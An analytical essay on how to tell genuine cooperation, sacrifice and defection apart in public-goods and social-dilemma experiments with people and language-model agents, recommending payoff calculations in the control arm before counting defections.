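Mistakes could also produce this pattern. A player that ignores the payoffs and picks an amount at random contributes half of its tokens on average in either game. An observer would take the tokens it gives for generosity when the MPCR is low, and the tokens it keeps for spite when the MPCR is high. Such confusion can also look like a response to other players, so *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated information about others' decisions from information about one's own payoff.

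One remedy is to design the game so that a player earns the most by contributing some but not all of its tokens, which lets it err by contributing either too much or too little. For example, suppose a player has 20 tokens. The first token it keeps is worth 2 points, and each further one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. Each contributed token returns 0.85 points to every player. The twelfth kept token is worth 0.9 and the thirteenth only 0.8, so the player does best to keep 12 and contribute 8, whatever the others do. If it contributes 10, only the last two tokens reduce its earnings, by 0.2 points in total. A researcher who counts all ten tokens as cooperation greatly overstates how much the player gave up.

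*Voluntary contributions to a public good* (Keser, 1996) reports an experiment in which the dominant strategy was to contribute part of the endowment. People contributed significantly more than the dominant amount, much as they do in games where that amount is zero. Overcontribution in those games therefore does not arise only because players cannot err by contributing less than zero. Random choice could still explain some of it, because it raises the average contribution above the dominant amount whenever that amount is less than half of the endowment.

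Spite can also increase cooperation. In *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues found that free riding declined over successive periods, and they attributed the decline to spite, not to altruism or kindness.

### People playing a program that never returns to cooperation

In most repeated games a player has to guess what its partner will do, so it is hard to say which choice was best. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the guesswork by telling people that their opponent was a computer program playing grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, which again puts the threshold at 0.5. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities (0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7). The best plan was to cooperate throughout the eight games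 above the threshold and defect throughout the other 16. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and the screen showed them the program's next move before each choice.

Much of the cooperation was in line with the incentives. At a continuation probability of 0.1, about 10% of the students and 26% of the online workers cooperated in the first round. At 0.7, the figures were 76% and 74%. But at 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated, even though always cooperating earned an average of 125 points and defecting earned 140. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in all 48 decisions.

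Kindness is unlikely to explain the excess cooperation at 0.4, because the partner was a program, and participants had no reason to doubt what it would do. Duffy and colleagues attribute it to inattention, with people working out the payoffs imprecisely and falling back on what usually works outside the laboratory. Consistent with this, participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection tended to earn more and make fewer errors.

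52% of the students and 54% of the online workers cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. The program was by then certain to defect, so cooperating cut their payoff for the round from 30 to 15. In a game between two people, a researcher might have recorded this as an attempt to restore trust. Participants also commonly cooperated at first and then defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last, and they did so more often as they gained experience. In a game between two people, this would have looked like betrayal or fear of betrayal.

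The same design would work with language-model agents. If an agent cooperates with a grim-trigger program below the threshold about as often as it does with other agents, its cooperation with those agents is weak evidence that it cares about them.

### Contributions under sanctions in "Corrupted by Reasoning"

In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose each round between a sanctioning pool and a sanction-free one, so an agent could end up alone in its pool, with an MPCR above 1. It would get back 1.6 tokens for each token it contributed, so it would earn 12 tokens more by contributing all 20 than by keeping them. Nobody else would gain from that contribution or lose if the agent withheld it. An agent that kept its tokens would still count as a free rider under the researchers' threshold of 5 tokens.

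In a sanction-free pool with two or more members, keeping everything is the dominant move within a round. Later rounds could change this only if a contribution led others to contribute more. In a pool of seven, a contributor loses 0.77 tokens for each token contributed, so the others would have to contribute about 3.4 more tokens in response for the contributor to break even. Other agents also cannot single out a past contributor for reward, because the experimenters shuffled the agents' labels every round.

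The sanctioning pool adds a second stage, in which each member has 20 more tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent buys either a reward that adds 1 to another member's payoff or a punishment that subtracts 3. Contributing can be an agent's best response if others spend tokens to reward contributors or punish those who withhold. In a pool of seven, an agent that withholds 20 tokens gains 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six assigns it one punishment token. Losing 16 reward tokens would also outweigh the gain. If every agent cared only about its own payoff in that round, none would spend tokens and withholding would still be dominant.

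The published averages allow an estimate of how much the agents spent on rewards and punishment. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total payoff. Rewards cancel out across the group, and each punishment token lowers the total by 4, including the token itself. Agents run by Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, so without punishment their average payoff would have been 51.2. They earned about 47, which implies roughly one punishment token per agent per round. The researchers report 0.06 punishments for each reward. If that is a ratio of tokens, each agent received about 15 to 20 reward tokens a round. An agent that missed out on these rewards by withholding its contribution would have lost about as much as it gained, or more. Contributing was therefore plausibly the best response, although the averages don't show how strongly the rewards depended on each agent's contribution.

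The agents' written reasons fit this reading. One Llama agent expected its contribution to "influence others' decisions regarding rewards and punishments" and so benefit it further. Among models with high, stable cooperation, a classifier found arguments about fostering cooperation in 91.5% of the reasons for contributing and arguments about maximising the agent's own payoff in 84.5%. Most of the reasons evidently included both kinds of argument.

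Contributions are easier to interpret in the sanction-free pool. Each model has 525 decisions, from five runs of 15 rounds with seven agents, so the published percentages can be converted into counts.

| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Decisions made in the sanction-free pool | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer, both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 13 | 0 |
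| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 216 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 9.3 | 300 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 378 | 364 |

Llama's high rate shows that its agents kept contributing in a group that could reward and punish. It is almost no evidence of whether they would contribute when doing so lowered their own payoff, because they made only two decisions in the sanction-free pool. GPT-4o's rate has nearly the same limitation.

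GPT-4o-mini's contributions are much better evidence of cooperation. All 216 of its contributions in the sanction-free pool exceeded 5 tokens. At most one agent per round can have been alone in that pool, so no more than 75 of these contributions came from a lone agent. In the remaining 141 or more, the agent gave up part of its payoff in that round for others who could not penalise it.

The same reasoning leaves at least 187 such contributions for o3-mini at its low setting. The researchers compare this and other reasoning models unfavourably with Llama. They describe o3-mini's steady contributions of around 10 tokens as rigid rule-following, which may be right about the motive. But measured by payoffs, these contributions were sacrifices, and the study contains almost no comparable ones from Llama.

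At least 217 of o1-mini's 364 low contributions came from the sanction-free pool. When other agents were in that pool too, withholding raised o1-mini's payoff and lowered theirs, so the label fits. This doesn't show that o1-mini is less willing than Llama to make a sacrifice, because the two models mostly played under different incentives. An experimenter could compare them by assigning both to the sanction-free pool.

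Robustness tests by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues partly address this. They changed the multiplier to 1.2 and 2.5, weakened the punishments and made them more expensive, with one run for each change. Llama's contributions stayed between 92% and 94% of the endowment. This could mean that Llama contributes regardless of the incentive, or that the rewards, which were still available in every run, were enough to keep contributing profitable.

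Choosing the sanctioning pool is also an ambiguous sign of cooperation. According to the published rules, only its members receive the 20 extra tokens, and they may keep what they don't spend. An agent that believed this had a reason to join even if it didn't want to sanction anyone. The payoffs suggest that agents in both pools got the tokens. Otherwise o1-mini's agents, which chose the sanctioning pool only 28% of the time, could have earned at most 28.8 tokens a round on average, but they earned 39.8.

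The Llama agents may have shown more generosity in their rewards than in their contributions. A reward costs the giver a token, and the recipient cannot repay it in the next round because they cannot identify the giver. The published results report rewards only relative to punishments.

### Altruism with and without a cost

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes more explicitly than a contribution count can between help that lowers the helper's own utility and help that does not. The researchers placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. When a share ρ of a neighbourhood's places is occupied, each resident's utility is 2ρ up to half full and 1.5 − ρ above that, so it peaks at 1 with 25 residents. The researchers classify each move by whether it raises or lowers the mover's own utility and the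 total utility of all residents.

| Mover's own utility | System utility rises | System utility unchanged | System utility falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Win-win | Neutral self-gain | Selfish gain |
| Unchanged | Costless altruism | Futile move | Inadvertent sabotage |
| Falls | Altruistic sacrifice | Pointless self-harm | Lose-lose |

For example, an agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 27 to one of 23 has a utility of 0.96 before and after. Its old neighbours gain from the extra space and its new ones from the company, by 1.44 in total, so the move is altruistic but involves no sacrifice. If the agent starts in a neighbourhood of 26 instead, its utility falls from 0.98 to 0.96 and the others gain 1.42 in total, which makes the move an altruistic sacrifice. An agent run by DeepSeek-R1 made such a sacrifice and gave the small personal loss and the large collective gain as its reasons.

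Li and colleagues' main results combine the two categories as "Altruistic Actions". These made up 53.8% of actions for Gemini-2.5-pro and 51.9% for DeepSeek-R1 when agents had no message board, and at most 0.3% for o1-mini and o3-mini. The researchers define altruism as an immediate sacrifice of personal utility, but costless altruism involves no sacrifice. An agent that always put its own utility first, and considered the group only to break ties, would make every costless move and refuse every costly one. The combined figure does not separate such an agent from one that gives something up. Exact ties arise only for certain pairs of neighbourhood sizes, so they may have been rare. The researchers also plot all nine categories as heat maps, but the table does not show how much of the 53.8% was sacrifice.

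Counting altruistic sacrifices also hides their size. DeepSeek-R1's agent gave up 0.02 to bring the others 1.42. An o1-mini agent refused to give up 0.52 to bring the others 0.92. If it had agreed, each move would have counted as one altruistic sacrifice, though o1-mini's would have been 26 times as large. The same o1-mini agent made another move that gained it 0.02 while the others lost 1.46, which is better evidence of o1-mini's priorities than this refusal.

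The categories also don't directly show what happens to everyone else, because the system's utility includes the mover's own. The effect on the others is the change in system utility minus the change in the mover's utility. In a "neutral self-gain", the others lose exactly what the mover gains, so the move is harmful despite its name. In "pointless self-harm", they gain exactly what the mover gives up. By this scheme, a reward token in the sanctioning pool of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would be pointless self-harm, since the giver loses one token and the recipient gains one.

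### Earning more while falling behind

Whether a contribution is the best move also depends on what the player is trying to maximise. In the example of four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 5, everyone ends with 20 if all keep their tokens. If one player contributes everything, the pool pays 25 to each, so the contributor ends with 25 and the others with 45. The contributor earns 5 tokens more than it would by withholding, but drops from joint first to last. Because everyone receives the same share of the pool, a player that contributes 20 tokens finishes 20 behind one that contributes nothing, whatever the multiplier. Withholding is therefore dominant for a player that wants to finish ahead of the others, even when the multiplier makes contributing dominant for one that wants the most tokens.

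*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies mathematical models of populations in which players revise their choices over time by fixed rules and occasionally switch at random. Under two standard rules, the Moran process and Fermi imitation, players tend to copy those who currently earn more. The paper proves that if every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half under these rules. One half is the share that would result if payoffs had no influence. The limit holds even when the multiplier exceeds the number of players, so that each player would earn more by contributing.

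The outcome changes if players look at their own payoffs instead. Under introspection dynamics, a player compares what it earns with what it would earn from the other action. Under aspiration dynamics, it compares its earnings with a target. In calculations for groups of two to eight players with multipliers above the group size, the long-run share of cooperators exceeded one half in 90% of the parameter sets under each of these two rules, and in none under the two copying rules.

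These players follow formulas, but relative payoff can also matter in experiments with language-model agents. The prompts of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues included each agent's rank in previous rounds, which gave it a reason to withhold if it cared about its place. An experimenter who keeps only the top scorers from each group would also favour agents that withhold. In the example with a multiplier of 5, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with 5 fewer than if it had contributed them, and the other three end up with 75 fewer in total. Withholding therefore counts as a defection if the agent's gain is measured by rank, but not if it is measured in tokens.

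## Calculating whether defection pays in the control arm

Before comparing treatments, an experimenter can work out whether the actions recorded as defections paid the agents that took them. The control arm is the place to do this. If withholding or over-harvesting doesn't pay there, the agents face no dilemma that a sanction or a message could solve, and a fall in recorded defections in the treatment arm needs another explanation. The check has four steps:

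1. Fix the objective that the agents received and the number of rounds it covers.
2. Read from the control arm's log what the other agents did at each recorded defection.
3. Holding those actions fixed, calculate the actor's own gain compared with cooperating, and the harm to others.
4. Keep the label "defection" only where both are positive.

The second step matters most in games where the sign of a defector's own gain depends on the partner's move. In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4, and one who defects on a defector gets 2 instead of 0. If a log contains 100 defections and the partner cooperated in 80 of them, only the other 20 pass the check. When players choose at the same moment, the experimenter can also calculate whether defecting pays more on average. If 80% of partners cooperate, defecting earns 0.4 points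 less on average than cooperating, so a player who knew the odds had no selfish reason to defect. Defecting pays more on average when fewer than two thirds of partners cooperate.

### Which option is the defection

Changing the objective can even change which of two options is the defection. In this table, the first number in each cell is the player's and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
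|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player picks B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the numbers are rewards, B gives the player more whatever the partner does (10 against 6, or 2 against 0), but both players do better if both pick A than if both pick B, so B is the defection. If the numbers are penalties, A gives the player a smaller penalty in either case, but both do better if both pick B, so A is the defection. Because both readings give a Prisoner's Dilemma, a mix-up would be hard to notice, even though it would turn a cooperation rate of 70% into one of 30%.

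Two papers by largely the same team use this matrix but describe it differently. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gives the ordering as T = 10 > R = 6 > P = 2 > S = 0, which treats the numbers as rewards and would make B the defection. But it labels A as defection, reports results as total penalties, and describes one model's apparent attempt to maximise its penalties as an error. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the ordering as T < R < P < S and also labels A as defection.

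Which reading is right depends on the prompt the agents saw. Both studies used FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models. According to Han and colleagues, its dilemma prompt describes a criminal interrogation in which outcomes are penalties and each agent must minimise its total. Their label is therefore correct for that prompt. Huynh and colleagues print the prompt for their public goods game but not the one for the dilemma. If they used the same FAIRGAME prompt, their label is also correct and only the printed inequality is wrong. Without seeing the dilemma prompt, readers have no grounds for claiming that the cooperation rates Huynh and colleagues report are reversed.

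They also ran the game with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, but the matrix they print for this version has two cells swapped. A player who picks A against B gets 1.0, and one who picks B against A gets 0. If these are penalties, B is better for both the player and the pair, so there is no dilemma and picking A is just a mistake. This may be a misprint, but it is worth checking because the paper reports frequent defection at this scale. Han and colleagues guarded against such errors with a program that released data only if the payoffs recorded in each game matched the intended scale.

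Their own prompts have a different problem, which they disclose. The Arabic and Chinese versions call the four outcomes penalties but then ask the agent to maximise a reward. An agent that takes the goal sentence literally and tries to get large numbers will pick B for selfish reasons, but the log will record the choice as cooperation. Games in these two languages make up 40% of the total.

One of their results suggests that the confusion may go further. Each agent was also told either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, agents run by Qwen3 235B, a model from Alibaba, picked B 91 percentage points less often when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish. Since the study weights its five languages equally, Arabic and Chinese can account for at most 40 of those points. The gap must therefore average at least 85 points in English,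 French and Vietnamese, where the wording is consistent. Han and colleagues say that their data don't establish the cause. The agents may have taken larger numbers to be better, or understood "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogators. In either case, the payoffs make option A the defection, but agents that chose it may not have been trying to defect.

Every choice of A in a single round passes the check, because it saves the player 4 penalty points against a partner who picks A and 2 against one who picks B, and adds 6 or 8 to the partner's penalty. In the logs, however, an agent's payoff was almost uncorrelated with its own cooperation (−0.015) and strongly correlated with its partner's (0.916). This is likely because each agent played a copy of the same model, so agents that cooperated more also tended to meet more cooperation, which made up for the points they lost by cooperating.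 An experimenter who compared the average scores of cooperators and defectors would have concluded that defecting gained nothing, so the comparison has to hold the partner's action fixed. Over the full ten rounds, the gain also depends on whether the partner retaliates.

### Listing the profitable deviations before counting any

With a complete payoff table, an experimenter can find every situation in which defecting would pay before running a single model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, did this for broken promises. In their games, each player first announces an action and then privately chooses one, which may differ. For every possible set of announcements, a program calculates what a player would earn if everybody kept their word, and what it could earn by changing only its own action. The difference is the incentive to deviate:

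Γ = (best payoff available if the others do as announced) − (payoff if everyone does as announced).

Γ is a player's own gain from its best deviation compared with keeping its promise, calculated as if the other players do what they announced. A profitable opportunity exists wherever Γ is above zero.

The researchers then classify each deviation by its effect on the player's own payoff and on a measure of group welfare chosen for each game. A "selfish" deviation, the only kind that corresponds to defection, raises the player's payoff and lowers the group's welfare. A "win-win" deviation, which can include slack harvesting, raises the player's payoff without lowering the group's welfare. A deviation that doesn't raise the player's payoff is "altruistic" if the group benefits and "sabotaging" otherwise.

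The possible categories of deviation depend on the game. In the public goods game, and in a game where diners split the bill equally, every profitable deviation is selfish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or everybody suffers a large loss, no deviation is selfish. The same is true of the El Farol Bar game, where going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go. A model cannot break a promise selfishly in those last two games, so its never doing so is not evidence of restraint. Shi and colleagues therefore divide the number of deviations in each category by the number of situations in which that category was possible.

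Nine models played six games in groups of three, four and five. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations on average. In games with two actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by deviating.

The models' overall promise-breaking rate of 56.6% is no evidence that they looked for chances to profit. An agent that ignored the announcements and always played the same action would break its promise more often. If each announcement is equally common, it would do so in half of the situations in the three games with two actions and in five-sixths of them in the three games with six actions, an average of 67%. The 70% of profitable opportunities that the models took is better evidence, since an agent choosing between two actions at random would take only half.

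Shi and colleagues also assigned the models' promises, so that every model faced the same situations, and asked each model only for its private choice. A language model judged the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and in most cases found no stated awareness of breaking a promise. This is consistent with agents that worked out which choice had the highest payoff and gave little attention to the promise.

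The incentive Γ also assumes that everybody else keeps their word. Suppose only one player announces that it will volunteer, and it then drops out. The program classifies this as sabotage, because the whole group suffers the loss if the others do as they announced. Shi and colleagues point out that the player may have been gambling that somebody else would volunteer. In an experiment where several models play each other, the researcher can repeat the calculation using the actions in the log instead of the announced ones.

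### Measuring the payoffs when there is no table

In many games, nobody can write down the payoffs in advance. An agent in one of Guo and colleagues' games takes up to 400 steps in a trial, and the value of each step depends on a map, hidden rules and four other agents. A researcher can instead estimate the two curves of a Schelling diagram experimentally, by forming groups with every possible number of cooperators, letting them play, and averaging the scores of cooperators and defectors separately.

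Guo and colleagues trace this use of the diagrams to a 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which treats cooperation as a property of an agent's whole way of playing rather than of single moves. Hughes and colleagues followed in 2018 with their restricted agents. Guo and colleagues ran all five agents on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. They varied the number of agents given the cooperator prompt from zero to five, gave the rest the defector prompt, and ran three episodes of five trials with each mix.

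In OpenHarvest, the apple-picking game, the defectors' curve is above the cooperators' curve for every number of cooperators, so defecting has a positive own gain whatever the other agents do. In OpenCleanup, the river-cleaning game, a defector earns more than a cooperator when the other four agents cooperate, but less when they defect. A lone cleaner therefore sacrifices nothing. An agent that leaves the river dirty when nobody else is cleaning hurts itself as well as the others, so its idleness fails the check.

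To use these curves for a control arm, the researcher has to know how many of the other agents were cleaning. Guo and colleagues report the effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the work. It is 2 if two agents each do half the work and 1 if one agent does it all. This number fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. As more agents stop cleaning, the gain from stopping shrinks, and at some point the next agent would lose by stopping.

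Comparing two agents in the same group can badly exaggerate what an agent gains by defecting. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna run, one agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, while another noted that it had cleared 49 cells and eaten none. The cleaner wouldn't have gained 39 apples by joining the harvest, because fewer apples would have grown and more agents would have competed for them. To measure the gain, the researcher would have to rerun the trial with that agent's cleaning removed.

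The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' conclusion about their mixed groups, in which five different models play together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went on cleaning while two other models almost stopped, and it earned far less than in a group of its own copies. The researchers say that it lowered its own return by sustaining the public good. But the other four agents differ between the two groups, so the comparison shows only that Claude was worse off with these partners. That would be true even if cleaning was its best available move. To show a sacrifice, the experimenter would have to run the same mixed group with a Claude agent that doesn't clean and find that it earns more.

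In OpenHarvest's mixed groups, Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and one of its notes reads "Apples held back mostly go to others." The curves support this reasoning, because an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating even when all four of the others defect. Its defection also harmed the others if a defector earns more with one cooperator in the group than with none. In that case, the label of defection is correct, although the agent was responding to the others' over-harvesting.

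These curves come from GPT-6-Luna playing two assigned roles, and other models might produce different ones. In OpenHarvest, groups of Claude agents averaged 13.5 points per agent and GPT-6-Luna groups 8.9, partly because Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage and GPT-6-Luna only 42%. Waiting for apples to ripen and regrow may benefit only groups that can do it well. An agent without an assigned role may also behave differently from both roles. Replaying the control arm's own games with one agent's behaviour replaced, as in the stock comparison for the lake, avoids both problems but requires many more runs.

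### A reserve that runs out

*Draining the Energy Commons* reports an experiment in which an agent that takes more today may itself go short later, as in the fishing lake. Four agents run by the same model play electricity users who also generate power. Each has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is normally 2.75 kWh short even if it stores all its surplus in its own battery. It can draw on a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or let the grid cover the rest at a high price. It can also give some of its surplus to the reserve.

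The reserve holds 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it refills by rS(1 − S/60), where S is its level and r the refill rate, so it refills fastest when half full. Heavy use slowly reduces its capacity. The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own supply "for as long as the run lasts" and warns that heavy drawing lowers future capacity for everyone. The agents cannot communicate and don't know that a run lasts 24 rounds.

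The four agents together are 11 kWh short every night. The researchers changed only the refill rate, so that the reserve's fastest refill was above, equal to or below this shortfall. They measured the damage as a reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve ended each round below half of its current capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half, and a gap of 1 means it ended every round empty. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

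| Condition | Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Equality | 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Higher scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Under higher scarcity, 29 of the 30 runs ended with a practically empty reserve. At least 93% of the energy the agents had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run. Telling the models to reason harder reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two models.

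If the prompt or the reply format made agents drain the reserve regardless, they would drain it under abundance too, and they don't. But the abundance condition doesn't show that the agents adjust to the state of the reserve. Agents that always store all their surplus, switch nothing off and request whatever they lack would also keep the reserve at least half full under abundance or equality. Under higher scarcity, if the loss of capacity is ignored, the same habit would empty the reserve in round 15, for a reserve gap of 0.58, with requests over the first twelve rounds averaging 1.11 times the fastest refill. Grok's agents emptied it in round 14 on average, with a gap of 0.576 and requests of 1.11 times the fastest refill, so they seem to have followed this habit until little was left. The jump between equality and scarcity may therefore come from the refill rate alone, with no change in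 the agents' behavior.

### Would self-interested agents have drained it?

*Draining the Energy Commons* compares these outcomes with two optimisation benchmarks. Both start each round's score at zero and subtract the energy taken from the grid and half of the demand switched off. A discount factor γ sets the weight of later rounds. At γ = 0.95, each round counts 5% less than the one before. The first benchmark, the social planner, chooses one policy for all four users to maximise the group's total score. The second, open access, lets each user maximise its own score and searches for a set of policies in which no user gains by changing only its own policy.

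At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks keep the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions. Users need to switch off little electricity to achieve this. Even under higher scarcity, the reserve holds steady at half full if each user switches off 0.46 kWh a night. At a discount factor of 0.90, open access produces gaps of 0.356 under scarcity and 0.582 under higher scarcity, close to Grok's. The gap is zero again from 0.94 upwards.

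So four self-interested users who cared enough about later rounds could have kept the reserve and been better off. The researchers call the depletion self-defeating because the same agents that drained the reserve later had to do without it. They compare the agents to impatient optimisers but don't claim to have measured how much weight the models gave to the future.

That answers the question for a group in which everybody holds back. The published rules also let us estimate whether a single agent would have gained by holding back while the other three went on drawing, as they did in the actual runs. Suppose four agents have the fixed habit described above, under higher scarcity, and in round 2 one of them switches off 1 kWh of demand that it would otherwise have met from the grid. It loses 0.5 on the benchmark's scale. The extra energy in the reserve grows, and when the reserve runs out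 in round 15, there are about 5.1 kWh more to share, or 1.3 kWh each. The agent gains 1.3 if it would otherwise have taken that energy from the grid, and half as much if it would have switched off more demand.

The table turns this round to give the agent's own gain from drawing the extra kWh in round 2 and not saving it.

| Discount factor | Own gain if it later takes the missing energy from the grid | Own gain if it later switches off demand |
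|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (all rounds count equally) | −0.78 | −0.14 |
| 0.95 | −0.16 | +0.17 |
| 0.90 | +0.18 | +0.34 |

The other three agents together lose about 3.8 kWh in every case, so drawing the extra kWh clearly harms them, but it doesn't always benefit the agent that draws it. Each agent is prompted to maintain its supply for the whole run, with no indication that later rounds matter less. On that objective, drawing the extra kWh leaves the agent worse off, so the label "defection" fails the check. If an agent allows for a 5% chance of the run ending after each round, its discount factor is in effect 0.95, and whether it gains depends on how it will cope with the shortage. Grok's agents seem to have covered about a quarter of their shortage from the grid and the rest by switching off demand. Drawing the extra kWh in round 2 leaves the agent better off in both columns only at a discount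 factor around 0.90.

The result also depends on the round. If the agent saves the 1 kWh in round 6 instead, the group has about 6.4 kWh more to share in round 15, and the wait is shorter. At 0.95, saving then benefits the agent whether it would otherwise have used the grid or switched off demand, though only slightly in the second case. At 0.90, it still benefits the agent if the alternative is the grid. Experimenters may therefore reach different verdicts depending on which deviation they test and in which round.

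The same objection applies to the open-access benchmark. It includes only policies that contribute, switch off and request the same fractions in every round, which excludes drawing heavily for a few rounds and then stopping. The search also accepts a solution once the best departure it finds improves a user's score by no more than 5%. The claim that self-interest sustains the reserve at 0.95 holds for the departures that the researchers tried, but a self-interested user might still gain from one that the search missed or one that improves the score by 5% or less.

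One further condition is evidence against impatience as the explanation. In it, the researchers restored a fast refill rate and raised demand in proportion. Even with a discount factor of 0.90, open access then leaves a gap of only 0.193, while the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. The fixed habit gives about 0.71, close to Grok's 0.717. For Grok at least, a rule that ignores later rounds fits the results better than a calculation that underweights them.

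## What the agents' choices in the control arm can confirm

The defection rate in the control arm shows only how often agents defect, not whether defecting benefits them. In the electricity experiment, the agents kept drawing energy, although an agent that wanted to keep its supply for the whole run would have done better to save early on. An experimenter can find out whether defecting benefits an agent by calculating the agent's own gain from the payoffs and the other agents' actions.

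### Four combinations of payoff and choice

The table assumes that the action harms others, so only the actor's own gain is in question.

| | Agents often defect | Agents rarely defect |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting pays | The game is a dilemma, and agents take the selfish option | Agents pass up a gain, for reasons the rate doesn't show |
| Defecting doesn't pay | Agents harm others without gaining | Cooperating is in each agent's own interest |

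To test whether a penalty or a message solves a social dilemma, an experimenter needs a control arm in which defecting earns more than cooperating and agents often defect. But the log doesn't show that they defect for the higher payoff, because an agent that always picked the second option would leave the same record whenever defecting was listed second.

If defecting pays and agents rarely do it, researchers can say that the agents gave up a gain, but not whether they did so out of concern for the others, out of habit or because they overlooked it. If defecting doesn't pay but agents often do it, a treatment that stops them may have corrected a mistake, so researchers shouldn't credit it with resolving a conflict of interest. If defecting doesn't pay and agents rarely do it, selfish agents would have behaved the same way.

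Inferring from a 95% defection rate that agents gain by defecting requires assuming that they choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Researchers often set out to test that very assumption, so they still need to do the calculation.

People don't always choose what pays most. Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, put 98 people in groups of seven for ten rounds. In the baseline condition, a player who defected always got £1, while a player who cooperated got £1 if at least four of the seven cooperated and nothing otherwise. Cooperating could never earn more than defecting, yet participants cooperated in 70% of rounds. Anyone who inferred the payoffs from these choices would have wrongly concluded that cooperating paid better.

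Whatever the others choose, defecting in this game never both benefits the player and harms someone else. If exactly three others cooperate, defecting costs each of them £1 and earns the player nothing extra. If fewer than three cooperate, it saves the player £1 and harms nobody, because the others fail anyway. If four or more cooperate, it makes no difference to anyone. But players must choose without knowing how many others will cooperate. If each of the other six cooperates with a probability of 70%, defecting gains the player 7 pence on average and costs the others a total of 56 pence. Cooperating then means giving up a small expected gain for a much larger expected benefit to others. This fits the finding by Konovalov and colleagues that a standard model of concern for other people's payoffs can explain the average cooperation rate.

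### Rates with no room to move

If the defection rate in the control arm is near zero, a treatment meant to raise cooperation can barely lower it, which is known as a floor effect. In GovSim's fishery, for example, over-usage by GPT-4o agents was 0.35%, so no treatment could have lowered it by more than 0.35 percentage points.

Suppose an experimenter records 100 decisions in each arm, and agents defect twice in the control arm and never under the treatment. If the treatment had no effect and the two defections fell at random among the 200 decisions, both would be in the same arm about half the time. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a treatment that eliminates defection from one that does nothing. The same control arm would be useful for testing something that might reduce cooperation, such as adding an agent that overfishes.

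A ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end of the scale. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline close to the ceiling for defection. The study had six models play four one-shot games with every combination of partners, and told each agent to maximise its own points. The more recent models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), defecting gains an agent 1 point and reduces its partner's score by 2 whatever the partner does, so defections in that game pass the check.

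A mechanism that increases cooperation can raise scores well above this baseline. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the agents averaged 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions. But a mechanism that made the newer models more selfish would barely have changed their scores.

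The advantage of defecting is less clear-cut in the study's Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each claim between 2 and 5 dollars. If the claims are equal, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets their claim plus 2, and the higher claimant gets the lower claim minus 2. A claim of 2 counts as full defection. It earns more than a claim of 5 against a partner who claims 2, 3 or 4, but less against one who claims 5 (4 dollars instead of 5). The defections pass the check here because the partners usually defected too.

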